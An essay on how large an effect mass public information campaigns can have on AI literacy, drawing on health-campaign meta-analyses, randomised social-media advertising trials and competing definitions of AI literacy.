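# What mass public information campaigns can and cannot achieve for AI literacy

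## What a public information campaign is, and what AI literacy is

A public information campaign is an organised effort to inform or influence a large population within a set time, mainly through mass or social media. Governments have run such campaigns for decades to persuade people to wear seat belts, give blood or stop smoking. Several governments now run them, alongside free online courses, to teach whole populations about artificial intelligence (AI). Hardly anyone has evaluated these new programmes, so most of the evidence on what they can achieve comes from older health and safety campaigns and from recent experiments with AI warnings and lessons.

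Rice and Atkin (2009), in *Public Communication Campaigns*, define a campaign as a deliberate attempt to inform, persuade or motivate a large and fairly well-defined audience, generally for noncommercial benefit. It takes place within a given period and uses organised communication that involves the mass media, often supported by personal contact. Kopfman and Ruth-McSwain, in *Public Information Campaigns*, add that the sponsor is traditionally a government, though other bodies use the same methods.

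A mass-enrolment course, such as the University of Helsinki's Elements of AI, is free and open to everyone but reaches only people who choose to sign up. It can then hold their attention for hours, whereas a campaign advertisement reaches people who never asked for it and holds their attention for seconds. School teaching differs from both because pupils have to attend and a teacher follows them for years.

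Product advertising uses the same channels as a campaign but serves the seller. With AI the border is blurred, since the companies that offer free lessons often sell the tools they teach. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia, in *We must act on AI literacy to protect public power*, complain that Britain, lacking a national programme when they wrote, had come to rely on company materials that show AI in a flattering light and turn learners into customers. (Both founded organisations that work in this field, and Duarte's built a free course with the Scottish Government, so they have a stake of their own.)

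Political advocacy is harder to separate from public information campaigns. Rice and Atkin use the communication scholar William Paisley's distinction between public service campaigns, whose goals most interested parties support, and advocacy campaigns, whose goals important parties dispute. Smoking moved from one category to the other over time, while AI falls into both at once. Few people would object to an advertisement advising them to check a chatbot's medical advice with a doctor, but "learn AI or be left behind" and "AI will take your job" are contested claims about the economy.

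### From exposure to action

To work, a campaign must take people through a series of steps, and some drop out at each one. Suppose a country of ten million adults runs a campaign about criminals who use AI to imitate a relative's voice on the telephone. The campaign advises every family to agree on a password, which a caller asking for money must give. The percentages below are invented, and each applies only to the people who completed the previous step.

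| Step | What has to happen | Share who get through | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The message reaches the person | 80% | 8,000,000 |
| Attention | The person notices it and takes it in | 50% | 4,000,000 |
| Understanding | The person grasps the danger and the advice | 50% | 2,000,000 |
| Belief | The person accepts both as true | 50% | 1,000,000 |
| Intention | The person means to agree on a password | 50% | 500,000 |
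| Action | The family agrees on one | 50% | 250,000 |

In the table, 2.5% of adults reach the end, although no single step looks like a failure. Rice and Atkin list a more detailed set of thirteen steps, from the psychologist William McGuire, which include liking the message, storing it in memory, retrieving it at the right moment and, last, encouraging others to do the same. If four in five of the people who reached each step completed it, about 5.5% would complete all thirteen.

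We can use the same multiplication to compare ways of spending extra money. More advertising could at best raise exposure from 80% to 100%, bringing the final figure to 312,500. A clearer message that raised understanding from 50% to 75% would bring it to 375,000. Campaign managers tend to know best how many people saw or heard the message and how often, but exposure is only the first step.

People don't always follow McGuire's steps in order. Rice and Atkin call the steps only "possibly sequential", and a grandfather may adopt the family password because his daughter saw the advertisement, without having seen it himself. The bigger difficulty for AI comes at the end of the sequence, when people have to act on the message. Buckling a seat belt is the same act every time, but "Be careful with what AI tells you" covers hundreds of acts in situations that the campaign's designers cannot foresee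 and that the person has to recognise unaided.

### Separating a campaign's effect from everything else

Some of the 250,000 families would have agreed on a password anyway, because a bank or a newspaper had suggested it. If 100,000 would have done so, the campaign's effect is the other 150,000. Nobody can observe that number directly, so researchers have to estimate it.

The cleanest way is a randomised experiment. Researchers randomly assign half of, say, 2,000 volunteers to watch a film about AI and half to watch one about gardening, then give everyone the same test. Since chance decided who saw which film, a gap in the scores too large for chance to explain must come from the film. The experiment doesn't show how many people would see the film and pay attention to it in ordinary life, because the researchers asked the volunteers to watch it. If the film raises correct answers by 10 percentage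 points in the laboratory, and 40% of the population would see it and pay attention (as in the table), the gain across the population is nearer 4 points.

A before-and-after survey has the opposite strengths. Researchers ask the public the same questions before and after a real campaign, so the result includes the real losses, but also the effects of everything else that happened in between. This is a serious weakness for AI, because over a year people try chatbots at work, read about them and hear about them from their children, whatever the government does. Running the same survey on the same dates in a comparable region that had no campaign removes part of the problem.

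A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies into one estimate, usually giving larger studies more weight. Researchers first convert the results to a common scale, usually one of two effect sizes: r, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation, or d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Pooling reduces the influence of chance in single studies but doesn't correct a flaw that all of them share.

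### What counts as AI literacy

AI literacy means knowing what AI systems are and do, being able to use them, and being able to judge their outputs, limits and risks. For example, an AI-literate person knows that a chatbot can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one, can get a helpful summary from it, and can judge that a summary of a tenancy agreement needs checking while a summary of a film plot does not. People can have heard of AI without having any of this knowledge or skill. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia note that Collins Dictionary made "AI" its word of the year for 2023, and that people were not necessarily more knowledgeable as a result.

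A person can have some of these abilities without the others. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, a review of how researchers measure them, Verí (2026) points out that someone may know a great deal about AI and still rely on it badly, while someone with little technical knowledge may check its claims rigorously. A campaign that teaches how neural networks learn could therefore succeed in raising people's knowledge without improving their judgement.

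European institutions have written two differing definitions of AI literacy. Article 3(56) of the European Union's AI Act defines it as the "skills, knowledge and understanding" that allow providers, deployers and affected persons to deploy AI systems in an informed way and to become aware of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harms. *AI literacy*, a guidance page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, quotes the definition in full. The wording comes from product regulation and fits the general public awkwardly. In the consolidated law of July 2026, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces, a "deployer" is someone who uses an AI system other than in a personal, non-professional activity. So the definition covers a pensioner who asks a chatbot about her heating bill at home only as an affected person. The Act's AI literacy duty concerns organisations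 and the people who operate AI for them.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, builds its definition of AI literacy around the citizen. It announced a recommendation on AI literacy in September 2026. The official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Literacy for Democratic Societies* (Council of Europe, 2026), sets out three dimensions. The technological dimension covers how AI systems function, including their dependence on data and their probabilistic nature. The practical dimension covers using them safely and effectively. The human dimension, which has priority, covers AI's effects on people's thinking, relationships, rights and democratic institutions. The audience is "all segments of the population", a phrase already used in the organisation's 2024 treaty on AI, as *Discussion paper on Draft Recommendation on AI literacy* (Holmes,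 2025) shows.

The choice between these definitions determines what a campaign has to achieve. By the Act's definition, an office worker is doing well if she writes good instructions for a chatbot and knows its typical errors, even if she has never wondered how her bank decides on loans. The Council of Europe also wants people to be able to refuse to use AI, challenge an unlawful automated decision and take part in deciding how society governs the technology, so by its standard she still has much to learn. Some of this broader model's content is open to dispute, however. One of its guiding principles is that AI is "unable to truly think, understand or reason like humans". Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about that, so a test that marked it as the right answer would treat a contested position as knowledge.

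### Self-rated and tested literacy

Most attempts to measure AI literacy rely on people rating themselves. Verí reports that a systematic review had found 16 scales by mid-2024, of which 13 used self-rating and only three used tasks with right and wrong answers. Self-rating is cheap and suits telephone surveys, but it is a poor guide to what people can do.

In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave 288 serving and trainee teachers in Taiwan both a self-rating and a test. In one self-rating item, teachers said whether they agreed with "I am skilled in using AI applications to help me complete daily tasks". In one test item, they chose which of four classroom tasks called for a high "temperature", the setting that makes a chatbot's output more varied (the answer was brainstorming new designs for a game character). Correlations between the parts of the self-rating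 and the parts of the test ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. One cluster of 43 teachers rated themselves highly but scored low, and another cluster of 59 rated themselves low but scored near the average.

Verí's small meta-analysis found even less agreement. It pooled three studies with 2,765 people in total and found r = 0.055 (95% interval −0.047 to 0.156), so the true correlation could be zero. The estimate is shaky because all three studies come from one research programme, and the largest, which carries 77% of the weight, reports a correlation and a significance level that are inconsistent with each other. Still, nothing in either paper suggests that one measure could replace the other.

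One likely reason for the mismatch is that "skilled" has no fixed meaning. A person who uses a chatbot every day to write emails feels fluent, and that task doesn't show him what he doesn't know. Someone who has just taken a course has seen how much there is to learn and may rate herself lower. It is unclear whether training inflates confidence, even within the Taiwanese study. Its results section reports overestimation only among teachers who had already learned about AI, but its discussion describes overestimation as milder in that group than among the others.

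A campaign advertisement with a cheerful "you can do this" message could raise people's ratings of their own skill without improving it. Confidence helps because people who doubt that they can carry out a recommended action often do not try. Psychologists call the belief that one can carry out such an action self-efficacy. But too much confidence may stop people checking what AI tells them. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), an analysis of a skills survey of Canadian adults, treats overconfidence about one's own test performance as a rough proxy for the risk of over-trusting AI, because people who trust an automated system too readily tend to stop checking its output.

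Tests of AI literacy also have problems. One problem, which seat-belt campaigns don't share, is that they go out of date as AI improves. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025) used a published AI literacy test on a robotics course for the US Navy and found items that assumed humans were better than AI at proving mathematical theorems and understanding irony. Progress in AI had made both assumptions outdated, so a trainee with current knowledge would have lost marks.

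Results from the same course show that a government could honestly report success or failure depending on which test it used. Thirteen trainees in the second cohort took short quizzes before and after each unit on AI, and their scores rose clearly. They also took a revised general AI literacy test before and after the whole course, and those scores did not rise by more than chance could explain. The quizzes repeated identical questions, which inflates the gain, and thirteen people are too few to rule out a real gain on the general test.

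Many programmes report neither and count enrolments or certificates instead. Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief on staff training, points out that completion records show that training took place, but finding out whether understanding improved requires an assessment.

### Four outcomes that can move apart

Governments and their critics hope or fear that public information campaigns will affect knowledge, inequality, AI anxiety and the accuracy of people's beliefs about AI's risks. Inequality here means the knowledge gap, the difference in knowledge of a topic between people with more and less education or income. AI anxiety is distress or unease about AI, as distinct from a considered judgement that it is risky. Misperceptions about AI's risks are beliefs at odds with the best available evidence, or held with more certainty than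 the evidence allows.

Truer beliefs are the hardest of the four to score, because someone has to decide what is true. In a 2023 British government survey, 34% of respondents chose "humans will lose control of AI" as one of the greatest risks. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia link that answer to misleading narratives about AI, but many AI researchers consider the worry well founded.

In the telephone campaign example, again with invented numbers, the share of graduates who know that AI can imitate a relative's voice rises from 50% to 80%, while the share among everyone else rises from 30% to 40%. Both groups know more, but the gap between them has doubled from 20 percentage points to 40. Anxiety has also risen, because some viewers who were never troubled by the telephone now dread it. Beliefs about risk have become more accurate in one respect and less accurate in another, since people are right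 that the fraud exists but some wrongly conclude that most unexpected calls are fake.

Real data also hint that people can know more about AI without viewing it more favourably. Verí describes a test that Klein-Avraham and colleagues gave to 800 internet users in Israel. People who knew more about AI's role in society, and about how far its output counts as knowledge, trusted generative AI less. The study cannot show that learning lowered their trust, because people who were already wary of AI may have read more about it. Even so, a ministry that pays for AI lessons can't assume they will speed up adoption.

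## How large the effects of campaigns are

Researchers who have pooled results from health campaigns since the 1960s find small effects. Out of every hundred people, a few more do what the campaign asks than would have without it, and the gain in knowledge is somewhat larger.

### The main pooled estimates

Snyder, Hamilton and colleagues pooled 48 US health campaigns, with 168,362 respondents, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Mediated Health Communication Campaigns* (2004). The correlation between campaign and behaviour was largest for seat belt use (r = 0.15) and smallest for sexual behaviour (r = 0.04). The researchers excluded campaigns confined to schools or workplaces, and experiments that showed films to small groups, so their figures come from ordinary life, where many people miss or ignore the message. In an earlier conference paper on 48 US campaigns, *U.S. health campaign effectiveness*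 (2000), Snyder and Hamilton put the average correlation at r = 0.09.

A 2016 meta-analysis by Anker and colleagues pooled 63 studies that measured people before and after a campaign, both in communities that had the campaign and in communities that did not. The effect was r = 0.05 for behaviour, r = 0.10 for knowledge and r = 0.02 for self-efficacy, people's belief that they can carry out the advice. The self-efficacy result could be due to chance, a discouraging sign for anyone who hopes that information will make people feel more capable with AI. In *The impact of mass-media campaigns on physical activity*, den Braver, Garcia Bengoechea and colleagues (2022) gave the meta-analysis's methods the lowest of four quality ratings.

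The two averages for behaviour, 0.09 and 0.05, are closer than they look because some of the American campaigns announced that the police would enforce a law, for example by stopping drivers to check seat belts. Campaigns with an enforcement message changed the behaviour of 17% of the population on average, according to a summary of the 2004 paper by the Communication Initiative, a network for people who work in development communication. The figures without enforcement were 5% for campaigns to start a new behaviour and 3% for campaigns to stop an old one. An AI literacy campaign usually has no enforcement to announce, so 3% to 5% is a better guide to its prospects than the overall average.

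### What a correlation means in people

A correlation of 0.05 sounds like nothing at all. To see what it means, suppose that half the people in a study lived with a campaign and half did not, and that each person either does the recommended thing or doesn't. The difference between the two groups in the share who do it is then

difference = r × 2√(p(1 − p))

where p is the share who do it across both groups together. If half of all the people act, p is 0.5, the square root is 0.5, and the difference equals r. So r = 0.05 means 5 percentage points: 52.5% act in the campaign group and 47.5% in the other. If a fifth of people act, the same r means 4 points, or 22% against 18%.

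The table applies this to a country of 50 million adults, using the correlations from Snyder and colleagues.

| Topic of campaign | r | Extra adults acting if half act on average | Extra adults acting if a fifth act on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | 0.15 | 7.5 million | 6.0 million |
| Oral health | 0.13 | 6.5 million | 5.2 million |
| Drinking less alcohol | 0.09 | 4.5 million | 3.6 million |
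| Heart disease prevention | 0.05 | 2.5 million | 2.0 million |
| Smoking | 0.05 | 2.5 million | 2.0 million |
| Breast and cervical screening | 0.04 | 2.0 million | 1.6 million |
| Sexual behaviour | 0.04 | 2.0 million | 1.6 million |

These figures apply if the correlation comes from comparing a population that had a campaign with one that did not, as in the studies that Anker and colleagues pooled. Some studies instead compare people who encountered the campaign with people who didn't. The gain then applies only to those who encountered it. If they were 60% of adults, the 2.5 million figure would fall to 1.5 million.

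Whether two million people is a good result depends on what the campaign costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that the family-password campaign against voice-imitation fraud costs £25 million and leads two million more adults to agree on a password, at £12.50 each. Suppose also that one in every thousand of them would otherwise have lost £20,000 to a caller whom the password would have stopped. The average saving is then £20 per person, so the campaign pays for itself even though it doesn't change what 96% of adults do. If the effect were one percentage point instead of four, each additional adult would cost £50 and the campaign would lose money. Mass campaigns are more likely to save money when the cost per head is tiny, but a planner needs to know the effect to within a percentage point or two to judge whether a campaign is worth funding.

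Health campaigns have long been used, but the evidence on their value for money is limited. NIHR, the British public funder of health research, reports moderate evidence that anti-smoking campaigns are cost-effective and weak evidence for campaigns on exercise and salt. On diet and exercise, *Evidence on the effectiveness and equity of population-based policies* (2024) describes two reviews that contradict each other. The 2017 review rated the evidence as high quality and the campaigns as highly cost-effective, while the 2022 review rated the evidence as low or very low quality and reached no conclusion. The reviews had only one original study in common.

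### Awareness, knowledge and behaviour

The gap between effects on knowledge (0.10) and behaviour (0.05) in the 2016 meta-analysis also appears in reviews that use different methods. In *Mass media to communicate public health messages in six health topic areas*, Stead, Angus and colleagues (2019) combined 36 systematic reviews on smoking, diet, illegal drugs, exercise and sexual health with single studies of alcohol campaigns, for which they found no earlier review. They concluded that campaigns can improve knowledge and awareness but may not be able to change behaviour directly. Smoking campaigns made more people intend to quit, but the evidence conflicted on whether more people actually quit. Results were best for sexual health, with gains in knowledge, condom use and visits to clinics. The certainty of the findings was low for all six topics.

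Den Braver and colleagues summarise 22 reviews of exercise campaigns, which found consistent effects on awareness but mixed effects on exercise itself. One of the reviews, by Cavill (2004), covered 15 campaigns. Where researchers measured awareness of the message, it was usually high, between 38% and 97%. Of the six campaigns with results for steps between awareness and exercise, such as knowledge or intention, three showed a significant gain. Ten of the 15 campaigns had no significant increase in exercise, and where there was an increase, it was in subgroups who were probably keen already. Fourteen of the 22 reviews received the lowest quality rating, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of reviews suggests.

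The size of the effect can also depend on which behaviour researchers measure. *Do mass media campaigns improve physical activity?* (Abioye, Hajifathalian and Danaei, 2013) pooled nine studies with 27,601 people. Three of them measured whether people walked briskly for about 150 minutes a week, and people exposed to a campaign were 1.53 times as likely to do so. If 20% walked that much without a campaign, about 31% would with one, which is a far larger effect than r = 0.05. In the four studies that measured whether people got enough exercise of all kinds, the ratio was 1.02, or practically no effect.

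The walking result deserves some suspicion. All three studies came from one family of American campaigns aimed at inactive people in middle age or a little older. Each compared one area with one other, so a new riverside path in the campaign area would have looked like an effect of the advertisements. The campaign in Wheeling, West Virginia, also included a workplace walking challenge and doctors who "prescribed" walks. Still, a campaign could plausibly get people to take up one simple activity without changing how much they exercise in total. An AI campaign might likewise teach people to check a chatbot's references without making them more careful with AI in general.

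Alcohol campaigns come closest to pure information. *Effectiveness of Mass Media Campaigns to Reduce Alcohol Consumption and Harm* (Young, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 24 studies, most of them weak. People often remembered the campaigns and knew more about alcohol afterwards, especially where they had known little before. Thirteen studies measured drinking and found little evidence that people drank less. Reducing drinking was not a stated aim of most of those campaigns, so it would be unfair to call them failures. The same would apply to a government campaign that teaches what a neural network is but doesn't change how people use AI.

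The measured effects of campaigns against HIV are much larger. *Effectiveness of Mass Media Interventions for HIV Prevention, 1986–2013*, a University of Connecticut meta-analysis summarised by The Communication Initiative, covered 72 campaigns around the world. Condom use rose by d = 0.25 and knowledge of how to prevent infection by d = 0.39, roughly equivalent to r = 0.12 and r = 0.19. But these figures come from before-and-after comparisons, so they also reflect whatever people learned about AIDS from other sources in those years. The campaigns may well have caused part of the increase, since the gains were greater in poorer countries, where the need was greater, and after longer campaigns. Condom use also rose more where knowledge had risen more.

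A Hong Kong campaign that tried to teach a whole city one fact about antibiotics is a useful comparison for AI literacy campaigns. For six months it told people, mainly on television, that antibiotics do not help with colds and flu. *Assessment of global antimicrobial resistance campaigns conducted to improve public awareness* (2024), a rapid review, reports that 27.7% of adults surveyed afterwards could recall the campaign. The share who knew that antibiotics do not cure flu had risen by 7 percentage points, and the share who knew the same about viral infections by 4.1 points. These gains may overstate the campaign's effect because there was no comparison city.

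People learn much more when someone has them sit and watch the material than they do from mass campaigns. *Video-based interventions to promote HPV vaccination among individuals aged 9 to 26* (2026), a meta-analysis of films about the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine, found a gain in knowledge of 0.62 standard deviations, or about r = 0.30. The estimate rests on only five interventions, and its interval runs from 0.27 to 0.97. Most of that range is still well above the effect of mass campaigns, which is r = 0.10, or 0.20 standard deviations.

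### How many people a study needs

Detecting small effects requires large studies. Researchers usually plan a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (its power) and at most a 5% chance of finding an effect where there is none (its significance level). With two groups of equal size, each group then needs about 3.92 ÷ r² people, so halving the effect quadruples the number needed. That comes to about 390 people per group for r = 0.10 and about 1,570 for r = 0.05.

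Polls of 1,000 people before a campaign and another 1,000 afterwards would miss a true effect of r = 0.05 about four times in ten. Adding a comparison region means running four surveys, each with its own sampling error, and each needs about twice as many people as it would without the comparison. The total is roughly 12,500 interviews. A finding of "no significant effect" from a few hundred people is therefore almost no evidence of whether a national AI campaign worked.

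Even these sample sizes are too small, because they are calculated as if every respondent were independent. People in the same town read the same local news and talk to each other, so their answers tend to be similar. If only 1% of the variation in people's answers comes from which town they live in, 1,000 interviews in one town provide about as much information as 91 interviews with people scattered across the country. Adding more towns to a survey therefore helps more than interviewing more people in the same two towns.

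### Why recall is a poor guide

A cheap way to evaluate a campaign is to ask people afterwards whether they remember it and compare those who do with those who don't. This comparison nearly always overstates the campaign's effect, because people who already care about a subject are more likely both to know about it and to notice advertisements about it.

Suppose an AI campaign teaches nobody anything. Of 1,000 adults, 300 are interested in AI. Among those 300, 60% already know the fact the campaign is trying to teach, and 50% remember the advertisement. Among the other 700, 20% know the fact and 20% remember the advertisement. Of the 290 people who remember it, 118 (41%) know the fact, while 202 (28%) of the 710 who don't remember it know the fact. Comparing these two groups makes the campaign appear to have raised knowledge by about 12 percentage points, although it had no effect.

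*The Effectiveness of Social Media Campaigns in Improving Knowledge and Attitudes* (2025) covers 11 studies that measured the public's knowledge before and after a social media campaign on mental health, and only four found a clear improvement. Eleven studies compared people who were aware of a campaign with people who were not, and six found that the aware group knew more. Three studies made both comparisons and found no change in the population but more knowledge among those aware of the campaign. Perhaps these campaigns taught the people who noticed them, but too few people noticed to raise the average. We can't tell from this comparison, because people interested in mental health would have known more anyway.

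### Randomised trials of vaccine advertising

Social media companies can avoid most of this problem because they can decide at random who gets an advertisement. During the COVID-19 pandemic they did so on a scale that no television campaign has matched. *Digital public health interventions at scale* (Athey, Grabarz and colleagues, 2023) pooled 819 randomised experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In these experiments, 174 organisations, including health ministries and charities, spent $39.4 million on advertisements that reached 2.1 billion people between December 2020 and November 2021. Facebook then asked some users in each experiment one question about vaccines, such as how safe they thought the vaccine was.

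The advertisements raised the share of people who gave the answer the campaigners wanted by 0.55 percentage points, from about 55.7%. Across 2.1 billion people, that is 11.6 million who changed their answer, at a cost of about $3.41 each. The largest effect, 1.23 points, was on whether people knew where to get vaccinated locally, at a cost of $0.77 per changed answer. The estimated effect on willingness to get vaccinated was 0.10 points, which could be due to chance. However, only 40 experiments asked about willingness, so the true effect could still be as large as the overall average.

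Respondents in this study rated their own knowledge. They were asked "Do you know where people in your local community can go", and nobody checked whether those who said yes could name a clinic. People's confidence in what they knew may have grown faster than their actual knowledge, as it may have with AI literacy.

The experiments had to be pooled because a single one would need about 128,000 people in each group to reliably detect an effect of 0.55 points, and the average experiment had only 1,861 responses. Taken one at a time, 99 of the 819 experiments were significant at the 10% level, when chance alone would have produced about 82. Most of the organisations could not have known from their own results whether their campaign had worked. People who were due to see an advertisement but scrolled past it did not get the survey, and the comparison group had no such filter, so a small part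 of the recall problem remains. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and other characteristics and found the groups similar. Of the four researchers, one was an employee of Meta, which owns both platforms, another was a contractor for it, and a third had received research funding from it.

An effect of 0.55 points is about a tenth of what r = 0.05 implies, but the two figures measure different things. The older studies compared towns that had months of television, radio and posters with towns that had none. The Facebook experiments measured the effect of one more message, because people who did not get a particular advertisement still had vaccines on the news every night during the pandemic. Commercial advertising also does better than vaccine advertising. Athey and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,892 online experiments in which advertisements raised people's intention to buy a product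 by about 10% of its starting level, compared with 1% for the vaccine messages.

Athey and colleagues also estimate that each additional vaccination cost $5.68. They divided $3.41 by 0.6 because US counties with more favourable answers also had more vaccinations, about 0.6 per favourable answer. As the researchers point out, this relation between counties doesn't show that someone who gives a better answer because of an advertisement will then get vaccinated.

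Two trials that counted vaccinations found no effect. In *The impact of large-scale social media advertising campaigns on COVID-19 vaccination* (2023), Ho, Breza and colleagues randomly chose areas of the United States and France and showed Facebook users there half-minute videos in which doctors and nurses answered common doubts. Some versions asked viewers to pass the message on to friends. The videos reached 17.8 million people in the US and 11.5 million in France in the winter of 2021–22, and people watched them at rates above the industry norm. But only 0.6% of American users clicked through to the website, and five of them signed up to promote vaccination. First doses did not rise, and the trials were large enough to rule out gains of more than 0.16 percentage points in the US and 0.021 in France.

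The researchers favour the explanation that nearly everyone had made up their mind by that winter. Many of them had also run a Facebook trial in late 2020 that asked Americans not to travel for Thanksgiving and Christmas, and it reduced both travel and infections. Whether to stay at home for one holiday was a new question, and people had not yet formed firm opinions about it.

A third trial had a more hopeful but much less certain result. In *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023) report spending just under $100,000 to show YouTube users in 1,014 randomly chosen US counties a clip of Donald Trump recommending the vaccine. They estimated 103 extra vaccinations per county, or about one per dollar. The 95% interval runs from about 52 fewer vaccinations per county to 257 more, so the data are compatible with no effect. When the researchers counted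 the share of residents vaccinated and gave larger counties more weight, the result was no longer significant even by the lenient standard they had chosen, so I would not base a budget on the estimate of one dollar per vaccination.

### How far the figures apply to AI

Published estimates probably overstate what campaigns do. Snyder and colleagues included only studies from refereed journals and scholarly books, where disappointing results are less likely to appear. *A systematic review of second-hand smoking mass media campaigns (2002–2022)* found 73 campaigns, but only 13 had been evaluated in a peer-reviewed paper, so the results of the other 60 are unknown. Abioye and colleagues found statistical signs that studies were missing from their results on sedentary behaviour, and the apparent benefit vanished when they removed one weak study. The Facebook experiments are the main exception,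 because Athey and colleagues had nearly all of them, including the failures.

The 2016 meta-analysis covers studies from 1966 to 2012. For much of that time, a few television channels could reach most of a country in one evening. A government today has to buy advertising across many outlets to reach as many people. The Facebook and YouTube trials, where the effects were smaller, are therefore more relevant to an AI campaign.

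Most studies also follow people only briefly. Studies of two of the three walking campaigns followed them for just eight weeks, and Snyder and colleagues describe the effects they found as short-term. People forget what they learn from any campaign, but what they learn about AI can also become false while they still remember it. For example, someone who learned in 2023 to spot AI images by counting fingers may still remember that method, but it is no longer useful.

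Young and colleagues found the clearest gains in knowledge where people had known least, which gives AI campaigns an advantage over those about vaccines and smoking, since many people still know little about how AI systems work or fail. For a simple fact, such as that a computer can imitate a relative's voice, the evidence suggests that a campaign could raise the share of people who know it by between one percentage point (the Facebook experiments) and ten (r = 0.10 when half the population knows the fact). The gain from the Hong Kong campaign, which promoted one sentence about antibiotics on television for six months, falls in the middle of that range. None of these estimates covers the ability to judge an unfamiliar AI output, because health campaigns have rarely tried to teach anything like it.

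## The conditions under which campaigns work

The average effects are small, but some campaigns did much better and others had no effect. Seat belt use in North Carolina rose from 63% to 80% with the "Click It or Ticket" campaign, while campaigns that asked people to drink less have had little success. In *Use of mass media campaigns to change health behaviour*, Wakefield, Loken and Hornik (2010) reviewed campaigns on about twenty health topics. They concluded that a campaign is more likely to succeed if people see or hear the message often and over a long period, if it asks for an occasional act rather than a daily habit, if the services and products people need are easy to get, and if policy supports it. They say this list rests partly on their "collective experience". Few studies have changed one condition while keeping the others the same, so some items have much better support than others.

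### Enough exposure, for long enough

Advertisers measure exposure in gross rating points, calculated by multiplying the percentage of an audience that an advertisement reaches by the average number of times those people see it. If half the audience sees an advertisement twice, it earns 100 points, as *Does Digital Video Advertising Increase Population-Level Reach of Multimedia Campaigns?* explains.

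The best evidence that more exposure leads to more action comes from Tips From Former Smokers, a campaign that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention launched in 2012. In 2013 researchers randomly chose 67 of 190 local television markets to receive 1,600 rating points of advertising on top of the about 800 planned nationwide. In the chosen markets 38.8% of smokers tried to quit, compared with 34.9% in the others. Tripling the advertising reached few new people, since 87.2% of smokers in the chosen markets remembered the advertisements, compared with 75.0% in the others, so part of the increase in quit attempts probably came from repetition.

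Effects can also stall when the advertising shrinks. *Antismoking Media Campaign and Smoking Cessation Outcomes, New York State, 2003-2009* found that more smokers tried to quit as the state bought more advertising, and that progress levelled off when it bought less in 2008 and late 2009.

The evidence on how long a campaign should last is less clear. Robinson, Tansil and colleagues reviewed 22 studies in *Mass Media Health Communication Campaigns Combined with Health-Related Product Distribution*, written for the Community Guide, a US series of official reviews of public health programmes. The desired behaviour rose by a median of 10.0 percentage points in campaigns of up to six months, 0.7 points in those of seven to 13 months and 19.7 points in those of 21 months or more. Each figure is based on only four or five campaigns, so the low result for the middle group may be due to chance.

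Exposure alone is not enough. The US Congress spent nearly $1 billion between 1998 and 2004 on a campaign to keep young people off drugs, and the national evaluation found no improvement in their attitudes to marijuana or their use of it.

### Information that is new to the audience

Two of the most striking changes in the review by Wakefield and colleagues followed the spread of a new fact, though they do not list novelty as a condition. After national campaigns told parents to put babies to sleep on their backs, far fewer babies slept face down, and deaths from sudden infant death syndrome fell by well over half. In the United States, parents abruptly stopped giving children aspirin after news coverage linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness, and cases fell just as abruptly. Warning labels came later and brought a smaller drop.

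Parents in both cases learned something new, had strong reason to act on it, and could do so easily. It is impossible to say how much of the success was due to the novelty of the information and how much to the ease of the action. By contrast, most viewers of the COVID-19 vaccine videos that Ho and colleagues tested without success had probably already made up their minds.

### One specific action

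People tend to do the specific thing a campaign asks for without changing related behaviour. European AIDS campaigns in the early 1990s coincided with a steady rise in condom use among people with casual partners, but the number of partners did not change. Campaigns that told people to eat less fat had mixed results, and later ones that promoted fruit, vegetables and low-fat milk did better. The American walking campaigns seem to have increased brisk walking but not exercise overall.

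Wakefield and colleagues go further and argue that one-off or occasional acts, such as getting a vaccination, are easier to change than habits, but their own table gives little support for this. They find strong evidence of benefit only for smoking and road safety, which both involve behaviour that people repeat every day. (Smoking campaigns have been studied far more than any others, which helps to explain the strong evidence.) The correlations from Snyder and colleagues don't support the claim either, since seat belt use, a daily habit, has the largest, while cancer screening, which people need only every few years, has one of the smallest. Buckling a seat belt takes two seconds, whereas a screening appointment is unpleasant and easy to postpone. Judging by these cases, how simple and well defined the act is matters more than how often people have to do it.

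### Services and products that make the action possible

Cervical screening campaigns increased attendance where an organised service already sent women reminder letters. Wakefield and colleagues report that the campaigns had little or no detectable effect without such a service.

Robinson and colleagues reviewed campaigns that gave away or discounted a product, such as bicycle helmets, condoms or nicotine patches. Use of the product, or success in quitting smoking, rose by a median of 8.4 percentage points. They compared these campaigns with those in the meta-analysis by Snyder and colleagues, which gave nothing away. The desired behaviour rose by about 78% of its starting level with products and about 10% without. This comparison overstates the advantage of giveaways because the starting level in the product studies was typically under 10%, so a gain of a few points was a large percentage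 increase. The two sets of campaigns also had different goals.

Comparisons between similar campaigns give weaker results. Condom use rose by a median of 4.0 points in four campaigns that gave out condoms and 1.5 points in four that did not, but results varied so much within each group that the difference means little. Only one study tested the same message with and without a product. Calls to a telephone line for smokers rose by about 50% after the message alone and by about 100% when it came with the offer of a free cigarette substitute. Calling is not the same as quitting, but this is the most direct evidence in the review that providing a product adds to a message's effect.

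### Laws and enforcement

The belief that campaigns need enforcement comes largely from seat belt campaigns. Wakefield and colleagues add Washington State to the North Carolina example. Washington's version of "Click It or Ticket" raised seat belt use from 83% to 95%. The advertisements and police checks ran at the same time, so nobody knows how much the checks alone would have raised seat belt use.

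Research on drink-driving seems at first to contradict the belief that campaigns work better alongside enforcement. *A systematic review* (Yadav and Kobayashi, 2015) covered 19 studies of advertising against drink-driving. Crashes and injuries fell by a median of 15.1% where researchers had measured the effect of the advertising separately. In nine studies, the police had stepped up enforcement at the same time and the researchers had not separated the two effects. The median fall in those studies was 8.6%, and the results ranged from a 36.4% fall to a 14.6% rise.

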